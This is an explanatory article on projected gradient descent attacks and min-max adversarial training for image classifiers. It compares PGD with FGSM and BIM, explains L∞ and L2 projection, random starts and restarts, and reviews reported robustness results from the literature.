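# Projected gradient descent and the min-max view of adversarial training

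## Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. It takes many short steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's error, and returns to the nearest point of a fixed region around the original input whenever a step leaves that region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT built this search into training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each training image, PGD searches the region for the most harmful change, and the training step then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that harm. The approach is called "min-max" because training aims to minimize the maximum error that a change within the region can cause. It became the standard way to train image classifiers against deliberate tampering,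 and PGD became a standard way to test them.

### Losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a label. A neural network does this by computing one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest probability.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

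The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Training adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the pixels allowed to vary. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to adjust an image to lower or raise the loss, and an attacker wants to raise it.

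Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the gradient of the loss at x is g = (2, −0.5, 0.1). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Brightening the second by the same amount lowers the loss by about 0.005, and brightening the third raises it by only about 0.001.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that made the network return that label while keeping every pixel in the legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. They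 found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, an adversarial change averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0–1 scale) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

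*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets a limit on the size of the change and looks for the change that most increases the network's loss, rather than fixing the wrong label and minimising the change. In its best-known example, the network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change of 0.007 per pixel, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. PGD works on this version of the problem, in which even the worst change within the limit may leave the label correct.

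### The perturbation set

Mądry and colleagues define the attacker's limit as a perturbation set S, which contains the changes δ that the attacker may add to an input. In practice S nearly always contains every change up to some size ε (epsilon). Researchers mostly measure size with either the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the change's coordinates, or the L2 norm, which is the change's Euclidean length.

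For the three-pixel image, the change δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the attacker may make this change under the L∞ rule but not under the L2 rule.

The two sets also have different shapes. The L∞ "ball" is a box. In this example, the first pixel can take any value from 0.46 to 0.54, regardless of the other two. The L2 ball is round, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. For the same ε, the difference between the sets grows with the number of pixel values, n, because a corner of the L∞ box is at a Euclidean distance of ε√n from the centre. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm and pixel scale are also given.

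The set of allowed perturbations only roughly approximates the changes that should not alter the right answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no norm used to define such a set matches human perception perfectly. For example, a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels greatly, so it falls outside any small L∞ box, even though drivers would still read the sign correctly.

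Three datasets carry most of the experiments:

- MNIST holds grey-scale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels (784 numbers) in ten classes, and the usual L∞ limit is ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) in ten classes, and the usual limit is ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on the other.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes; early work on it often stopped at 16 on the 0–255 scale, since people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all.

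The MNIST limit is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and a person can still read a digit through a good deal of grey. But Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could identify the original.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner assume this access throughout, as the cautious choice when judging a defence.

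A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a network hosted by MetaMind using only the labels it returned. The network misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and feeds them to another. Papernot and colleagues did this by training a substitute network on MetaMind's labels and computing the examples from the substitute's gradients.

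In early measurements, adversarial examples computed on one model also fooled others, though not consistently. This transfer is surprising if one thinks of the examples as accidents of a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues computed examples on one small MNIST network and tested them on a second with narrower layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them. The second network made no errors on images with larger Gaussian noise. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) later transferred examples between quite different kinds of model, including decision trees, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on commercial services from Amazon and Google, using only 800 queries.

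### The Fast Gradient Sign Method

Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the simplest white-box attack, and PGD is built out of it. Close to x, the loss L is roughly a straight-line function of the change:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and +ε. Each term contains only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε; if it is negative, δᵢ = −ε. Putting these together gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

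x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). For the three-pixel image with ε = 0.04, the attack moves the image to (0.54, 0.16, 0.94), and the predicted rise is 0.04 × 2.6 = 0.104. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is twenty times smaller, because the L∞ rule limits each pixel separately and moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. An L2 attacker would move along the gradient, scaled to length ε, and so would mostly change the first pixel.

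The formula also shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the gradient at a CIFAR-10 image has an average magnitude of 0.01 per pixel value. With ε = 8/255, the predicted rise in loss over 3,072 values is 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96, enough to lower the true class's probability from 0.90 to about 0.34. Changing only three of those values would raise the loss by about 0.001. Random noise is much less effective because its positive and negative effects on the loss mostly cancel.

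FGSM finds the exact worst point in the box for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack also worked well on deep networks, which are not linear. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. They also argued that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data end up close to the same linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

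### Where the straight line fails

The derivation uses the gradient at x alone to choose a corner of the box. If the loss curves between x and that corner, the corner can be a bad choice.

Let t be the distance moved along some direction, and let the true loss be 2 + 2t − 10t². The slope at t = 0 is 2, so FGSM moves forward as far as it can. With ε = 0.05, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.1, and the true loss is 2.075, the highest within reach. With ε = 0.3, the approximation predicts 2.6, but the true loss is 1.7, below the starting loss of 2. The attack has overshot the maximum of 2.1 at t = 0.1. Someone who ran only FGSM here would conclude that the model resists attack.

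Real networks show something like this. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Accuracy fell by roughly half at ε = 2 (on the 0–255 scale) and then barely changed up to ε = 32, although if the loss were linear, a limit sixteen times larger would raise it sixteen times as much. Repeating small FGSM steps (the Basic Iterative Method, or BIM) reduced accuracy further at every ε below 48. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared the changes that one-step and multi-step attacks produce on an ordinary ImageNet network. Their average cosine similarity was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

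*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linear explanation directly by counting exactly how many linear pieces a network passes through along a given line. It found significantly more pieces along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and says this falsifies the assumption behind the theory. The result is evidence against the claim that an image and its adversarial version share one linear region. It doesn't show that FGSM should fail, because the attack only needs the loss to rise overall along the step, which can happen even when the line crosses many short pieces. Mądry and colleagues take roughly this middle position. They say that for small ε the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds nearly what PGD finds, but for large ε it isn't.

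### Defences in early 2017

According to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), only two of the many defences proposed by February 2017 had given significant protection, and an attacker with more computing power could easily break both.

Early adversarial training mixed FGSM examples into the training data. This cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) reported in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that iterative attacks usually still fooled networks trained this way.

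The other, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, with the aim of learning a smoother function. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation made the logits very large, which caused the standard attack to fail. They scaled the logits back down inside the attack, made two other minor changes, and made the network assign a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of images. A month later, in a longer paper, they reached 100% with new attacks.

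Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Goodfellow and Papernot give the extreme case of a model changed to return only its top label, without probabilities. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, but every image that fooled it before the change still fools it. An attacker can find those images with a substitute model and then use them against the original.

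Goodfellow and Papernot compared defending against adversarial examples to whack-a-mole. Each defence blocked one attack and left others open, and a low success rate for known attacks was little evidence of how a model would fare against the next one. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that an attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that a weak attack gives a useless bound. In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues complained that existing defences came with no clear account of what they guaranteed. They proposed to fix the set S of allowed changes first, then look for a network that withstands all of them.

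## The projected gradient step and how it compares with BIM

FGSM can overshoot because it takes one long step. PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one.

### The update

Let xₜ be the image after t steps, and let ∇L(xₜ) be the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. For an L∞ limit, the next image is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, and the step size α sets how far. If a step takes the image outside the allowed region, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed image, measured by Euclidean distance even when the L∞ norm defines the region.

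The word "descent" can be confusing because the attacker is trying to raise the loss. Raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative, so Mądry and colleagues describe the method as PGD on the negative loss function.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" prints a formula that mistakenly uses the gradient at the original image x in every step, instead of the gradient at the current image xₜ. If the formula were followed literally, every step would move each pixel in the same direction as the first, and the attack would end at the corner that FGSM picks.

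The one-dimensional loss from earlier, 2 + 2t − 10t², shows how much it matters to recompute the gradient at each step. Its slope is 2 − 20t. Let ε = 0.3 and α = 0.04. If the attack recomputes the gradient, t goes from 0 to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The slope is −0.4 at 0.12 and 0.4 at 0.08, so the attack then alternates between these two points. The loss at both is 2.096, just below the maximum of 2.1. If the attack always uses the gradient at t = 0, it moves forward until it reaches 0.3, where the loss is only 1.7. The formula in *AuxBlocks* (2019) has the same error and also omits the sign function.

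### Why the step uses the sign

Applying the FGSM argument to a small box of radius α around the current image gives the step α · sign(g), where g is the gradient at that image. This is the steepest-ascent step under the L∞ norm.

An L2 attack instead steps along the gradient g itself, scaled to length α. The step is αg/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Akhtar and Mian credit Miyato and colleagues with the one-step version of this attack.

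For the three-pixel gradient g = (2, −0.5, 0.1) and α = 0.01, the sign step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), with a predicted rise in the loss of 0.026. The L2 step is about (0.0097, −0.0024, 0.0005), with a predicted rise of about 0.021.

Neither step gets shorter when the gradient gets smaller. Textbook gradient ascent adds αg, so its steps become tiny when a network is very confident in the right answer. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. It is −0.1 when p = 0.9 and −0.0001 when p = 0.9999, and the pixel gradients shrink roughly in proportion. A raw gradient step would therefore be about a thousand times shorter at p = 0.9999 than at p = 0.9, while a sign step would still move every pixel by α. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that the method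 makes fast progress even when gradients are small. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason for using sign steps, which is that they make α easier to choose. On MNIST, α = 0.01 always means one hundredth of the range from black to white.

The drawback is that the steps don't shrink near a maximum either, so the attack in the one-dimensional example kept jumping between 0.08 and 0.12 without settling at 0.1. A smaller α would bring it closer but require more steps, and some later attacks reduce α as they run.

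### BIM as first published

Kurakin and colleagues had published almost the same attack, BIM, in 2016. It starts at the original image, so x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here the gradient is correctly taken at the current image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1. The clipping acts on each pixel separately. If a pixel's original value is x and its value after the step is z, then

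Clip(z) = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, z } }

The inner part raises z if it is below 0 or x − ε. The outer part lowers z if it is above 255 or x + ε.

The number of steps is min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), a rule of thumb meant to let the attack reach the edge of the box with a manageable amount of computation. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, where the two expressions are equal. For larger values ε + 4 is smaller, so ε = 32 takes 36 steps. Akhtar and Mian round down results that aren't whole numbers.

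A pixel that moves by 1 per step needs ε steps in one direction to reach the edge, and the spare steps allow for changes of direction. Each backward step uses two spare steps, one to move back and one to undo that move. At ε = 8, a pixel can step back once and still reach the edge. At ε = 16, it can step back twice, and a larger ε adds no more spare steps.

Kurakin and colleagues also gave a targeted version, which subtracts the sign step to lower the loss for a chosen wrong class. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because on ImageNet an attack that accepts any wrong label may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

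### Clipping to the box is already projection

For an L∞ limit, BIM's clipping and PGD's projection are the same operation, and the proof is short.

For pixel i of the original image, let lᵢ be the larger of 0 and xᵢ − ε, and let uᵢ be the smaller of 255 and xᵢ + ε. An image is allowed exactly when each of its pixels lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The projection of an image z is the allowed image p that minimises the squared Euclidean distance

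(p₁ − z₁)² + (p₂ − z₂)² + … + (pₙ − zₙ)²

Each term involves only one pixel, and the limits on that pixel don't depend on the others. Minimising the sum therefore means minimising every term on its own. If zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the best choice is pᵢ = zᵢ, which makes the term zero. If zᵢ is above uᵢ, the closest permitted value is uᵢ, and if it is below lᵢ, the closest is lᵢ. In one formula,

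pᵢ = min{ uᵢ, max{ lᵢ, zᵢ } }

This is the clipping formula of Kurakin and colleagues in shorter notation. BIM thus projects after every step onto the part of the L∞ box that lies within the valid pixel range. By the same argument, a program can clip to the box first and then to the pixel range, since the two operations together give each pixel the same value as the combined formula.

Take an image with two pixels, (100, 250), and let ε = 8 and α = 2. The first pixel may lie between 92 and 108. The second may lie between 242 and 255, because the pixel range ends before x + ε = 258. Suppose that both gradient signs stay positive:

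| Step | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (102, 252) | (102, 252) |
| 2 | (104, 254) | (104, 254) |
| 3 | (106, 256) | (106, 255) |
| 4 | (108, 257) | (108, 255) |
| 5 | (110, 257) | (108, 255) |

The attack reaches a corner of the allowed region at the fourth step and stays there, although the projection doesn't prevent it from leaving. If the second pixel's gradient later turned negative, the next step would take that pixel to 253.

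### Projection onto the L2 ball

An L2 limit applies to the length of the whole change, so clipping each pixel separately no longer works. Suppose ε = 2 and a step produces the change δ = (3, 4), which has length 5. The nearest allowed change lies on the straight line back to the original image, so we multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ = 2/5 to get (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

No allowed change is nearer to (3, 4) than (1.2, 1.6). By the triangle inequality, a vector of length at most 2 is at least 5 − 2 = 3 away from a vector of length 5, and (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 3 away. Clipping each pixel at ±2 would instead give (2, 2), whose length of 2.83 exceeds the L2 limit by 41%.

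*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the technical documentation of an open-source library from IBM, uses one definition of projection for both the L2 and L∞ norms. The projection replaces the change δ with the closest change, in Euclidean distance, whose norm is at most ε. For L2, this multiplies δ by the smaller of 1 and ε/‖δ‖₂, and for L∞, it clips each component of δ at ±ε.

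An altered image must also stay within the valid pixel range. A simple way to satisfy both limits is to rescale the change to fit within the L2 ball and then clip the resulting image to the range from 0 to 255. Clipping can't make the change longer, because each original pixel is already within the range and an altered pixel can only move back towards its original value.

Rescaling and then clipping may not give the nearest allowed point, though. Suppose the second pixel started at 254, so it can rise by only 1. Rescaling (3, 4) gives (1.2, 1.6), and clipping then gives (1.2, 1), which has length 1.56 and leaves some of the budget of 2 unused. The nearest allowed change is about (1.73, 1), which has length 2. It is 3.26 away from (3, 4), compared with 3.50 for the clipped change.

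More steps don't entirely fix this. If the gradient keeps pointing along (3, 4) and α = 1, the shortcut settles at about (1.53, 1), although the loss keeps rising up to (1.73, 1). With α = 0.1 it settles at about (1.71, 1), so small steps make the error minor. The exact projection needs a one-dimensional search that divides the whole change by a common factor, clips the result to the pixel range, and increases the factor until the length of the clipped change is no more than ε.

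Projection works the same way for any closed convex region, meaning one that includes its boundary and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such a region has exactly one point nearest to any given image. Moving an outside image to that point brings it closer to every allowed image, including the one with the highest loss. Clipping each pixel separately finds the nearest point when the region is a box. The main advantage of describing the attack as PGD is that projection also covers balls and other convex regions.

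### Step size and number of steps

An attack that starts from the original image and takes k steps of size α can move a pixel by at most kα. If kα is less than ε, the attack can't reach the edge of the box. For example, an attack with three steps of size 2 tests a limit of 6, even if the stated limit is 8.

If kα equals ε, a pixel reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient never changes sign. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), which describes a PyTorch library, illustrates BIM with four steps of 1/255 and ε = 4/255. A pixel that steps back once then ends only 2/255 from its original value. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) uses more steps, 2ε/α + 2 rounded down, which is enough for a pixel to cross the box from one side to the other.

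The last column of the table divides the greatest possible movement, kα, by ε.

| Setting | ε | α | Steps | kα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM example, Kim | 4/255 | 1/255 | 4 | 1.00 |
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| MNIST training, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Rule from *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, with α = 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.50 |
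| CIFAR-10 testing, Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5.00 |

The step size also determines which points inside the box the attack can reach. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at its original value can differ from it only by an even number from −8 to 8, so it has nine possible values. If the loss is highest at a difference of 1, the attack can only step back and forth across that point. Clipping at 0 or 255 can shift the pixel onto other values, as it did when the second pixel in the example stopped at 255.

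With α = 8, the only choices are −8, 0 and 8. With α = 16 or more, every step sends each pixel with a non-zero gradient to an edge, so the attack tries only corners of the box. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines BIM with α strictly between 0 and ε, which rules out both cases. A smaller α gives a finer search but needs more gradient computations to cover the same distance.

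The attack won't necessarily go to a point it can reach, because the gradients along the way determine its path. More steps give it more chances to correct its direction. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under seven steps of size 2, and 45.8% under twenty steps of the same size. On MNIST, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. These runs began at random points in the box, so the attack may have used some of the extra steps just to cross it.

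### One attack under two names

Under an L∞ limit, projection does not distinguish PGD from BIM, as the proof above shows, although many papers say it does. Mądry and colleagues never made that claim. They presented the multi-step form of FGSM as existing work and called it "essentially" PGD. The qualifier makes sense because textbook PGD adds the gradient itself, while the multi-step attack adds its sign.

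In the documentation by Nicolae and colleagues, the entry on BIM correctly describes a projection onto the ε-ball after each step, and explains that the library runs BIM as PGD with an L∞ limit and no random start. The next entry mistakenly gives projection as the "main difference" between the two attacks. *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) repeats that sentence almost word for word. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) states that PGD projects onto the ε-ball "instead of clipping". *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, also makes the mistake, describing BIM as PGD without a random start or explicit projection steps.

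Other papers treat the two as one method. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* puts them under the heading "PGD or BIM" and starts the attack at the original image. *AuxBlocks* replaces the name BIM with PGD. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes repeated FGSM with clipping as essentially PGD.

A third usage keeps both names and distinguishes them by the starting point. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) credits PGD itself to Kurakin and colleagues and treats the random start as an addition in Mądry and colleagues' defence. *CP-Guard+* (2025) describes BIM as PGD without random initialisation. The inventors of BIM made the same distinction in their 2018 competition paper. They called the name PGD "somewhat confusing" because it already referred to a much more general optimisation method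 and the older attacks used gradients and projection in the same way. They considered the random start a significant improvement because it made the attack stronger.

The number of steps is a less reliable way to tell PGD from BIM. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for up to 100 steps in their tests, far more than BIM's usual 10 at ε = 8, but their CIFAR-10 training used only 7.

Software adds to the confusion between BIM and PGD. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists them as separate attacks, with a switch in the PGD version that turns the random start on or off. Torchattacks has a similar switch, and Kim's example of PGD turns it off. The example takes two steps of 4/255 from the original image with ε = 8/255, so a user who copies it runs BIM under the name PGD. To make a "PGD" result reproducible, a paper therefore has to state the norm, ε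 and its pixel scale, the step size α, the number of steps and the starting point.

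## Random starts and restarts

To choose PGD's random start under an L∞ limit, the program draws a number uᵢ for each pixel, uniformly between −ε and +ε, and starts the attack at

x₀ = x + u

after clipping to the valid pixel range. A restart repeats the whole attack from a newly drawn point. The attacker needs only one success, so an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails to change its label.

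An attacker who keeps the best result for each image across several runs can lower accuracy below the average of those runs. Suppose one run fools a network on images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another fools it on images 2, 3 and 4. Accuracy is 70% under either run, so the average is also 70%. Keeping the better result for each image fools the network on four images, which lowers accuracy to 60%.

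Random starts move the attack away from the original image, where the gradient may be zero or misleading. They also let repeated runs reach different local maxima of the loss. In training, they vary the adversarial examples given to the network.

### When the gradient is zero at the image

If a single pixel can change by δ, with |δ| at most ε = 8, and the loss is max(0, |δ| − 2), then the loss stays at 0 until the change exceeds 2 in either direction, and rises to 6 at the ends of the range. BIM starts at δ = 0, where the gradient is 0. Each step is proportional to the sign of the gradient, which is also 0, so the pixel never changes, however many steps the attack takes.

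A uniform start lands in the flat part with probability 4/16 = 1/4. From a start at δ = 3, steps of size 2 take the pixel to 5, then 7, then 8, where the loss is 6. Five independent starts all land in the flat part with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

If a fraction p of the starting points leads to a successful attack, k random starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Restarts therefore help little when p is small. With p = 0.01, 20 starts all fail 82% of the time.

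A network trained on adversarial examples can have flat regions like this near its data. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter scales a pixel, subtracts a threshold and replaces any negative result with 0. Suppose the output is max(0, x − 0.2), where x is the pixel's value. For a black pixel, the output stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.2, so the gradient through this filter is zero. But with ε = 0.3 the attacker may raise the pixel to 0.3, which changes the output to 0.1. A uniform random start raises a black pixel above 0.2 with probability 1/6. If 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are black, about 100 of them will start above the threshold.

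If the threshold were 0.3 or more, no allowed change to a black pixel would get through the filter, and the zero gradient would reflect real robustness. The gradient at the original image is zero in both cases, so an attacker has to check other points in the box to tell them apart.

### When the gradient is misleading

Tramèr and colleagues found a different problem in an ImageNet network whose training had included one-step adversarial examples. Its gradients weren't small. Their average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary network of the same design. But the loss curved so sharply close to each image that the gradient there was a poor guide to the rest of the box. Their remedy, R+FGSM, takes a small random step before the gradient step:

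x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′))

Here z is Gaussian noise with one value per pixel, and α is smaller than ε. With ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, adding the random step to a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that used the gradient for both steps reached 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's gradient. On the ordinary network, the gradient was the better first step, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random step.

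The random step also uses up part of the attacker's allowance. With α = ε/2, about half of the pixels end where they began, because their random step and gradient step have opposite signs. Whether the random step still strengthens the attack depends on how bad the gradient at the image is. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' normally trained wide network from 32.7% under FGSM to 25.1%. When the same network was trained on PGD examples, the random step weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports that a random start weakens one-step attacks. The lost allowance matters much less for PGD, because an attack with many steps can recover from an unlucky start.

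### How much restarts lower measured accuracy

Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network using PGD with one start and with 20. The extra starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40-step PGD and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100-step PGD. Of the 10,000 test images, about 280 in the 40-step attack and 250 in the 100-step attack were classified correctly after the first run but misclassified after at least one of the others.

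Restarts can change the result for that many images although the same group found that the final losses for an image cluster closely, even over 100,000 starts. The label changes when the loss crosses some level, and if that level lies inside the cluster, a small difference between runs decides whether the attack succeeds.

Restarts matter less on some other networks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attacked a robustly trained ImageNet network with ε = 4/255. Accuracy was 30.28% with one start and 30.18% with ten. The MNIST box is about 19 times wider on the same pixel scale, which probably leaves more room for runs to end in different places.

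The returns also diminish on MNIST. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, cite a tuned PGD attack with 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts that lowered the accuracy of an MNIST network by Mądry's group to 88.21%. That attack requires 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 2,000 for the attack that gave 89.3%. Ordinary evaluations use far fewer. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps and three random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and kept the worst result for each image.

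### Starts that spread out the network's outputs

Uniform starts differ a good deal in their pixels but much less in the network outputs they produce, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel. Tashiro and colleagues measured the distance between a robust CIFAR-10 network's logits at different starting points and found an average of 0.38 for uniform starts.

Their alternative is to choose the start by its effect on the logits. For each restart, the program draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It takes two sign-gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, projecting after each step, and then runs PGD from there. With three classes and weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.1), the first two steps mainly raise the first class's logit and lower the second's. The next restart draws new weights, which move the outputs in another direction. The average distance between logits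 rose to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the gain comes from the varied directions, not merely from using gradients.

Tashiro and colleagues took the two extra steps out of the PGD budget, so that both attacks cost the same, and used 20 restarts for each:

| Robust network | Accuracy, uniform starts | Accuracy, output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
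| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The CIFAR-10 attack used 20 steps and 20 restarts, or 400 gradient computations per image. The tuned PGD attack that Tashiro and colleagues cite needed 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, or 180,000 computations, to reach 44.51%. On MNIST the gain was only 0.1 points. They suggest that the MNIST network is less non-linear, so varied inputs already give fairly varied outputs.

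### One start per batch in training

In training, Mądry and colleagues run PGD once for each image in a batch. They use no restarts because training goes through the data many times and each image gets a new random start on every pass. Wong and colleagues count 205 passes for the CIFAR-10 network, so each image gets 205 starts, although the weights change between starts.

A random start can put a pixel value too far from one face of the box to reach it during training. Mądry and colleagues use seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, so a value can move at most 14, while opposite faces of the box are 16 apart. A value that starts at −8 can reach only +6. If the gradient always pushes a value upwards, it reaches +8 only from a start of −6 or above, which is 7/8 of the range. About 384 of an image's 3,072 values would then fall short, each by at most 2. Starting from the original image, a value could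 reach either face in four of the seven steps.

On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by up to 0.4. This is less than the box's full width of 0.6, but it is enough for most pixels, which are black or white and have a range of only 0.3 after clipping to valid values.

The shortfall is larger when training uses fewer steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on two-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. With a training step size of 4/255, starting from the original image gave 48.43% accuracy, and starting from random points gave 45.06%. Doubling the step size raised accuracy with random starts to 48.07%. They found no benefit from random starts in multi-step training on the datasets they tried, and trained without them. This is evidence that PGD training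 doesn't depend on varied starts to work.

### One-step training with a random start

The case for random starts in training looked strongest for one-step attacks. Training on seven-step PGD needs seven gradients to build each adversarial example and one more to update the weights. One-step training needs two in total, but networks trained on plain FGSM examples had repeatedly failed against PGD.

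Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. It classified more than 90% of new R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. R+FGSM used half-sized steps for both the random start and the gradient step. Wong and colleagues instead drew the start uniformly from the whole box and took a full-sized gradient step before clipping. In their MNIST comparison over ten random seeds, R+FGSM training gave an average accuracy of 34.6% against PGD, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, while the new version gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

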